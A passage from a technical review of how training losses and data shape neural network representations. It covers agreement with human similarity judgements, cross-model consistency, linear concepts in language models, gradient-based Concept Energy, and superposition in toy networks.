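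Complete neural collapse would space the classes equally, which would also remove that arrangement. All nine networks score above 33.3% on the raw activations, so their representations of new images retain some similarity between related classes. Squared error separates the classes most and has the lowest score here. But cosine softmax also separates them strongly, so class separation doesn't predict agreement with people any better than transfer accuracy does.

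#### The best layer depends on the loss

For supervised ImageNet networks, the raw score is the better of the scores from the penultimate activations and the logits. The logits always did better with ordinary softmax cross-entropy, but the penultimate layer often did better with the other objectives. The transformed scores all come from the penultimate layer, so the raw and transformed columns of the table don't always refer to the same layer.

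The logits can't contain any information that the penultimate layer lacks, so their higher score means that the final layer's weights happen to emphasise the differences people care about. Comparing only the penultimate layers would therefore underrate softmax cross-entropy, even though those layers contain all the information in the logits. The logits' advantage doesn't extend to learning new categories. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained classifiers for 12 other datasets on features from the 16 convolutional networks, the penultimate layer did better than the logits in nearly every case.

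A repeat of the similarity analysis used two smaller sets of images, one of 118 and one of 144. Twenty people per set had arranged the images on a screen so that similar ones were close together. The training objective again had a substantial effect, and architecture again had little. A transformation fitted only to THINGS also improved agreement with these arrangements. This is good evidence that the transformation recovers something general about how people judge similarity rather than a quirk of the odd-one-out task.

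### Individual concepts

An overall score can hide large differences between concepts, so Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets into groups. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, which made a perfect score possible, and grouped them by the dimension on which the two similar objects score highest together. A triplet with a bus, a truck and a spoon would go into the "vehicles" group.

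On the raw activations, the networks ranked differently on different concepts. For vehicles, ResNets trained with cosine softmax did best, and the image-text models, which learn from captioned pictures, were among the worst. So the same loss that makes car models hard to tell apart makes the broader concept of a vehicle easier to distinguish. For one of the animal dimensions, ImageNet networks were the worst and image-text models did well. On tools, technology, paper and liquids, the best ImageNet network beat a far larger network trained on three billion images.

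After the transformation, the order was much more consistent. Image-text models and the network trained on three billion images scored highest on almost every concept, except for a few such as outdoor and powdery objects. Their lead was largest for sports-related and royal objects, which ImageNet networks represent poorly even with the best linear reweighting. The ImageNet labels may be the reason, since a crown and a throne look nothing alike and only their use connects them. Captions on web pictures may supply that connection, but the network trained on three billion images had no captions and also did well on these objects.

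Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear regression probe for each dimension to predict an object's score from the penultimate activations. For the leading dimensions, which matter most for people's choices, the regression explained more than 70% of the variance on held-out images in most of the networks. It did worse on the less important dimensions. VICE has fewer human choices from which to estimate these dimensions, so errors in their scores may explain part of the decline. Such errors lower the result for every network, so they can't explain the differences between networks on the same dimension. In the regression, the network trained on three billion images did better than the best ImageNet network on every concept, including those, such as tools, where its raw activations had done worse. For named human concepts, this is the most direct evidence so far that networks can rank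 differently on availability than on prominence.

### Larger models change the loss and the data together

Image-text models such as CLIP and ALIGN learn from images paired with text. Their contrastive loss moves each image's representation towards that of its own text and away from those of other images' texts. The image-text models in the study were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The study's other large network, ViT-G/14, is a vision transformer trained as an ordinary classifier, with sigmoid cross-entropy, on about three billion images from some 30,000 classes.

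In discussing their results, Muttenthaler and colleagues report 60% to 61.5% for all these models after the transformation. The appendix table, which may come from an earlier round of fitting, gives 56.8% to 58.1%. The table is the better basis for comparison with the ImageNet networks because it lists both groups. The large models also made almost no errors on triplets where people nearly always agree, while ImageNet networks got between 10% and 30% of these wrong.

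An image-text model differs from an ImageNet classifier in its loss, its images and the kind of label it receives, so its better score can't be credited to the loss. But some rows of the appendix change fewer things at once:

| Network | Training data | Objective | Raw | After transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Softmax cross-entropy | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, no labels | SimCLR (contrastive) | 46.7% | 54.5% |
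| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, no labels | SwAV (non-contrastive) | 43.9% | 54.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, no labels | RotNet (predict the rotation) | 40.3% | 47.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | Sigmoid cross-entropy | 37.5% | 44.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-21K | Sigmoid cross-entropy | 44.7% | 53.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP's image-text pairs | Image-text contrastive | 51.4% | 57.7% |
| ViT-G/14 | Three billion images | Sigmoid cross-entropy | 53.9% | 57.7% |

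The first four networks were trained on the same photographs. SimCLR and SwAV both learn by matching altered versions of a photograph, but only SimCLR also pushes different photographs apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that this improves agreement with people. SimCLR's raw activations do agree better than SwAV's, but the difference disappears after the transformation, where both methods slightly exceed softmax cross-entropy. A network trained without labels can therefore still represent the concepts people use. The choice of self-supervised task matters much more, since RotNet, which learns to predict how far a picture has been rotated, stays 6 points below softmax cross-entropy.

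The ViT-B/32 rows come closer to isolating the effect of the training data. With the loss unchanged, moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21 times as many classes, raised the transformed score by more than 8 points, which is more than the range across the nine losses. But in ViT-L/16, a larger transformer, the same change lowered the transformed score from 50.3% to 47.3%.

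ViT-G/14 is the strongest reason to doubt that the image-text loss causes the good scores. It was trained with sigmoid cross-entropy, one of the less successful losses in the ResNet-50 comparison, yet it matches CLIP's ViT-B/32 after the transformation. It is also much larger, but size made no consistent difference among the ImageNet models. Large and varied data seem to be enough for this level of agreement with people under either kind of objective. More data doesn't always help, though, since the image-text models reach similar scores despite a sixteenfold range in the number of training images. Networks trained on EcoSet scored lower than those trained on ImageNet, even though EcoSet's creators designed it to be closer to human experience.

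### Attempts to separate objective from data

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compares networks with one another instead of with people. It tests the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that capable models converge on a shared representation whatever their objective or data.

They computed the CKA similarity of every pair among 64 pretrained vision models on each of 23 datasets, then tested whether the pattern of similarities was consistent across datasets. Suppose the similarities between three models A, B and C on flower photographs are 0.8 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.4 for B and C. If the values on medical images are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, every similarity is lower by 0.2, so the correlation between the two lists is 1. Across all pairs of datasets, the average correlation was 0.76.

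The training objective was most clearly associated with this consistency. Similarities were most consistent for self-supervised models and least consistent for pairs of an image-text model and a supervised classifier. Image-text models were the most similar to one another. Transformers and convolutional networks didn't differ noticeably, and model size mattered less than the objective.

However, the training objective was strongly correlated with the training data in this collection of models. All models trained on ImageNet-21K were supervised classifiers, only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and none of those were trained on either version of ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this could confound their analysis. They argue that the amount of data matters less than the objective, partly because models trained on ImageNet-1K with varied objectives don't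 show the low consistency found in some other groups. They also found that training on less diverse data noticeably changes consistency, so their conclusion applies only to models trained on large and varied datasets.

The choice of layer is another confound, and the work on projectors gives reason to take it seriously. The self-supervised models' activations came from a pooling layer, which may be further from the training loss than the penultimate layer of a classifier or the output of an image-text encoder. Ciernik and colleagues say this may explain the higher consistency of self-supervised models. Consistency also doesn't measure which concepts a model represents, because the similarity between two models could stay the same across datasets even if both lack the same concept.

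They found that many pairs of accurate ImageNet models had dissimilar representations, but that accurate models had similar representations on datasets with a single type of object, such as flowers. When comparing losses, equal accuracy on ImageNet is therefore especially weak evidence that two networks represent the same things, perhaps because varied photographs can be classified using more than one set of cues.

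Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why models with the same objective resemble each other. They describe a network's activations for an object as

$$x = A\,(Z\odot M) + \eta$$

where $Z$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the object has, $M$ says how strongly the network weights each of them, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of the matrix $A$ are the directions that the network uses for the attributes, and $\eta$ is noise. $Z$ is the same for every network, whereas $A$ and $M$ can depend on the objective. In the zebra example, both networks have the same $Z$, and swapping the weights of "animal" and "striped" changes only $M$.

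This would explain much of the odd-one-out study's result. If the loss mainly changes $M$, the raw similarities should differ between losses, and a linear transformation should remove most of the difference. Bangachev and colleagues support this general account using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The rewritten versions were typically more similar across models than the original activations.

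But the model can't show whether a loss ever removes a concept, because it rules out removal by assuming that every attribute an object has receives a weight between two fixed positive bounds. The squared-error ResNet-50 fits this assumption least well, since it remains almost 5 points below the softmax network after the transformation. Its weights for some concepts may be too small to distinguish from noise, or it may not represent those concepts at all. A linear probe with a limited number of examples would give much the same results in both cases.

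## Linear concepts in language models trained with cross-entropy

Researchers have found linear directions in language models for many named concepts, such as sentiment, gender and the latitude of places (Lee, Canby et al., 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). Nearly all language models learn to predict the next token with softmax cross-entropy, and two theories explain why this training should give concepts their own directions. Neither theory compares cross-entropy with another loss, so neither can show that another loss would do worse. Most direct comparisons come from toy networks.

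### Why next-token prediction may preserve more concepts

A language model classifies each context by its next token. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 classes but only 768 penultimate activations, whereas an image classifier often has more activations than classes.

An image classifier's final layer can ignore some directions, but in a language model with 50,000 class vectors in 768 dimensions, every direction almost certainly affects some token's logit. Tokens also differ in many properties at once, so a model has to keep track of number, gender and language to give the right probabilities to "kings", "queen" and the French "reine". In a ten-class image task, by contrast, the class odds can depend on at most nine independent combinations of factors.

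The labels are also ambiguous. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the next word is sometimes "king" and sometimes "queen", so the model does best by learning the probability of each. The identifiability theorem for supervised classification relies on this kind of uncertainty, but it guarantees nothing about a property that doesn't help predict any later token.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves that if a model's cross-entropy is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, its features are within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of optimal on classification tasks that the paper calls natural.

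### Two routes from cross-entropy to linear concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simplified model of text. Each token corresponds to a yes-or-no value for every concept, such as "royal" and "female". A context settles some of these values and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles "royal" but not "female". The settled values determine the probabilities of the rest.

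A concept is linear in this theory if switching it on always moves a token's class vector in the same direction. The step from "king" to "queen" should be parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The first route to this result uses the log-odds. For a context with activations $x$, the softmax gives

$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen})}{p(\text{king})} = x\cdot(W_{\text{queen}}-W_{\text{king}})$$

Suppose the model gives "queen" against "king" the same odds as "woman" against "man" in every context that leaves gender open. The steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" then have the same product with $x$ in all those contexts, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to every such $x$. This condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is too strict for real language.

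Their second route uses the contexts that do settle the concept. If a context rules out "king", the correct probability is zero, and a softmax can only approach zero by making the logit gap ever larger. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem with the loss

$$L=\sum_c\left(e^{-\Delta_c\cdot x_1}+e^{\Delta_c\cdot x_0}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is the step for one pair of tokens, and $x_1$ and $x_0$ are the activations for contexts that establish the concept as true and false, respectively. The two contexts are the same for every pair, so if their activations stay fixed, gradient descent moves all the steps towards the same direction, the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. This preference for one solution among many is called the implicit bias of gradient descent.

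In an example with $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_0 = (-1, 0)$, the steps for two pairs start at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -0.5)$, which point in opposite directions. Training with cross-entropy changes only the first coordinate, which keeps growing. When it reaches 6, the steps are $(6, 1)$ and $(6, -0.5)$, and their cosine similarity is 0.97. Squared error with targets of 1 and −1 would stop the first coordinate at 1, where the cosine similarity is 0.32.

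Cross-entropy's apparent advantage here depends on the second coordinates left over from the random start. With smaller starting values or weight decay, squared error would also align the two steps. Jiang and colleagues don't make this comparison.

They also proved that training both the contexts' activations and the tokens' class vectors aligns them with each other if the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. Both proofs about gradient descent apply to this simplified loss, not to the full training of a language model.

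#### Simulations and LLaMA-2

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated data from random networks of three to seven yes-or-no concepts. They hid some of the concepts' values and trained a model with cross-entropy to predict the complete list. The average cosine similarity between steps for the same concept was 0.97 to 1.00 for the class vectors and 0.97 to 0.99 for the contexts' activations. The concepts remained roughly linear when the researchers left out some contexts, used fewer dimensions than concepts or replaced gradient descent with the Adam optimiser.

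They then tested LLaMA-2-7B, a pretrained language model. Using the same sentences in two languages, they averaged the difference in activations and compared it with the average difference in class vectors for each of 27 word-level concepts. The French–Spanish sentence difference matched the French–Spanish word difference better than it matched the others. The similarities were below about 0.35, much lower than in the simulations.

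In LLaMA-2's class vectors, the steps for different concepts were also nearly perpendicular, as the theory predicts for unrelated concepts. Lee and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too.

#### Limits of the explanation

The theory covers only the layer just before the logits. Lee and colleagues note that sentiment probes often do best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, which Jiang and colleagues' proofs can't explain. Lee and colleagues' survey also includes concepts that language models don't represent as a single direction. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle.

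Whether a linear probe finds a concept also depends on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. The training loss was the same in both cases, so the first probes' low accuracy would have been poor evidence that the loss kept the network from representing the pieces linearly.

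Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue instead that language models represent concepts linearly because the later parts of the network read them through linear maps. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear final layer with a small nonlinear network. The model got about 95% of new examples right, but a linear probe for the answer reached only about 20% accuracy. In some runs, the numbers formed a circular pattern anyway, and the linear probe succeeded.

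This is good evidence that a nonlinear final layer can remove the need for linear concepts. It doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' proofs, which assume a linear final layer. The formal theorem adds less than the experiment because it assumes that a linear map can extract the concept, which is most of its conclusion. The experiment varied the final layer but not the loss, so it doesn't show whether the loss matters when the final layer is linear.

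### Which concepts survive a narrow layer

A language model can't give every property of a text its own perpendicular direction. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (ICML 2026) addresses which directions the model keeps. In its theory, a fixed list of interactions (combinations of properties in the text) passes through a layer that has fewer dimensions than there are interactions. Under next-token cross-entropy, the model preferentially keeps the directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction.

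In the simplest case, where the directions are perpendicular, the priority of each one is its commonness multiplied by its usefulness. Two invented features illustrate the rule:

| Feature | Commonness | Usefulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb is in the past tense | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| The text has just quoted a chess move | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.05 |

If the model can represent only one of the two features, it should keep tense, even though the chess feature is ten times as useful when it occurs. In a collection of chess magazines, the commonness of the chess feature might be 0.20, which would raise its product to 1.0, and the model should keep it instead. Changing the training data can therefore change which concept a probe can read, even if the loss function stays the same.

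The general result is about a subspace, or set of directions, rather than named features. Real features are correlated, and different features can describe the same information. For example, $a$ and $b$ contain the same information as $a+b$ and $a-b$, so a score for each feature would depend on which pair the researcher chose. The theory avoids this by first whitening the interactions, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The subspace that the model keeps is then the same whichever features the researcher chooses.

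The model may therefore keep a mixture of features that has no name. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a one-dimensional layer keeps $0.8a + 0.6b$. The best linear probe would explain 64% of the variance in $a$ and 36% of the variance in $b$, so it could partly recover each feature even though the model represents neither on its own.

The paper tests these predictions in synthetic data, in transformers trained for the purpose and in pretrained language models. In all three, the predicted directions became the easiest to read with a linear probe. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective and selective directions for steering the model's behaviour.

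These tests support the rule for cross-entropy, but a similar rule holds for squared error. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and shift the outputs in mutually perpendicular directions. Leaving out a feature that has variance $v$ and shifts the outputs by $b$ per unit then adds $vb^2$ to the expected squared error. A linear bottleneck trained with squared error therefore keeps the features with the largest $vb^2$, which is again commonness times a measure of usefulness. The two losses may still keep different concepts, because they may measure usefulness differently.

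Frequency also affects when a model learns something. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective number of dimensions in OLMo and Pythia language models during training. It fell at first, rose as the models learned common short phrases, and later fell again. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, which separated the common tokens first. With the same loss, the pattern disappeared if all tokens were equally common or if the layer was wide enough to give each token its own dimension.

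Li and colleagues also found that the directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the ones that matter for a model's performance. When they kept only the top ten in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84% to 23%. Removing the top directions had little effect.

### When the loss acts on a concept

Another way to connect the loss to a concept is to measure where its gradient points during training. Wang and colleagues, who followed 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models, call their measure of this Concept Energy. It starts from the share of the gradient's squared length that lies within the directions of a concept's probe:

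$$\pi=\frac{\sum \|U^\top g\|^2}{\sum \|g\|^2}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to one layer's $d$ activations, and the matrix $U$ describes the probe's $r$ directions. The sums run over many next-token predictions. Concept Energy is $\log_2\left(\frac{\pi}{r/d}\right)$ minus the same quantity for the control probe, where $r/d$ is the share expected for random directions.

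For example, 16 random directions in a layer of 1,024 activations would capture 1.6% of the gradient on average. If the concept's directions capture 12.5%, which is eight times as much, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 3. If the control's directions capture 3.1%, which is twice as much as random directions, the logarithm is 1. The Concept Energy is the difference, 2, which means the concept's directions capture four times the control's share.

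In Pythia-1B, Concept Energy was positive in 59% of the measurements from the first 32 training steps and in 90% of those from step 64 onwards. Whether Concept Energy comes before the steepest rise in the probe's score depends on how one dates it. The table counts the concepts for which the Concept Energy event came earlier than the rise in probe score, at about the same time, or later:

| Concept Energy event | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
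|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so the loss often does not act on a concept at a single moment. The evidence better supports an early burst of pressure on most concepts than a general rule that pressure comes first.

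A model's behaviour can change well after its representation of a concept does. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, the probe's score rose fastest at around step 300 and Concept Energy peaked at around step 360. The model's own accuracy on agreement rose fastest at around step 1,400.

Wang and colleagues caution that Concept Energy doesn't establish that a model uses a concept. It also describes the gradient of only one loss, so a concept with high Concept Energy under cross-entropy might have just as much under another loss. Researchers could check this by measuring Concept Energy under the other loss.

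### Superposition in toy networks

A network stores features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. Three features can fit in two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. This works best when few features are active at once. If all three are active, their directions cancel out and the activations are the same as when none is active.

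A network can represent features linearly even when a linear probe can't always extract them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear extractability, which earlier work often treated as equivalent.

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Linda and Phil compared four losses in a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. The network had two hidden neurons, no nonlinearity and no bias, and its input had three to five features that were each either on or off. They ran each setting five times. With one active feature per input, softmax cross-entropy produced the clearest superposition. The fourth power of the error also gave a regular pattern. With four or five features, binary cross-entropy (a yes-or-no loss for each feature) made the network represent two features and drop the rest. Squared error gave no consistent pattern.

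Direct calculation for three features in two dimensions explains most of this. The table gives the lowest total loss over the three possible inputs:

| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth power | Softmax cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep two features, drop one | 1 | 1 | approaches 1.10 |
| Two features share a neuron | 1 | 0.25 | approaches 1.39 |
| Triangle | 1 | 0.11 | approaches 0 |

The total squared error is the same for both arrangements. The triangle makes an error of one third on every output, while dropping a feature makes a single error of 1. A fourth-power loss penalizes one large error much more than many small ones. Cross-entropy only requires the correct logit to be the largest, which the triangle achieves for every input.

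Linda and Phil suspected, but didn't prove, that the tie holds for any number of features when only one is active. This result follows from ordinary least squares. With $T$ features and $D$ neurons, the best linear decoder for any arrangement that uses all $D$ dimensions leaves a total squared error of exactly $T-D$. Squared error is therefore the same with or without superposition, so other influences can determine whether the network uses it. When Linda added noise to the inputs of an earlier toy network, the network stopped using superposition and used almost as few neurons per task as possible.

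This result depends on the output being linear. If the network instead sets negative outputs to zero, the triangle can reproduce all three inputs perfectly, so it also minimizes squared error. With two active features, none of the four losses produced a clear pattern.

A larger toy experiment supports the same conclusion. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained networks with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, few of them active at a time. When trained on squared error, the network learned half of the functions perfectly and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. A solution without superposition had about 26 times the loss of the fourth-power network.

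Earlier researchers interpreted the squared-error version of this task as a case of superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that Bhagat and colleagues later disputed this, arguing that the squared-error network mostly exploits a term that mixes the inputs.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that a loss can determine whether a network represents a feature at all. But the loss in these experiments explicitly rewards the network for reproducing or computing each feature, whereas concepts such as "striped" or "past tense" are not usually outputs. The limit on squared error also can't explain its poor transfer in the ImageNet comparison, because ResNet-50 had more penultimate activations than classes. This limit would be more relevant to a language model with a linear output, which has far more tokens than dimensions.

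### Language models trained with other objectives

Few experiments compare training objectives in language models, apart from work on GPT-2 trained with harmonic loss. No published study seems to have trained matched language models, some with cross-entropy and others with squared error, and then fitted linear probes for named concepts.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* analyzes cross-entropy and derives from it another objective, called Quad, which provably learns features that are useful for classification. Experiments supported this result. Cross-entropy is therefore not the only objective that can produce such features, although usefulness for classification is a broader measure than whether particular concepts can be read from the features.

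In larger models, the objective often changes after pretraining. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three later training stages. The effective number of dimensions rose during fine-tuning on example answers, which uses cross-entropy, and during direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. The stages used different data and each began where the previous one ended, so the objective may not be the cause. Li and colleagues didn't fit concept probes at each stage.
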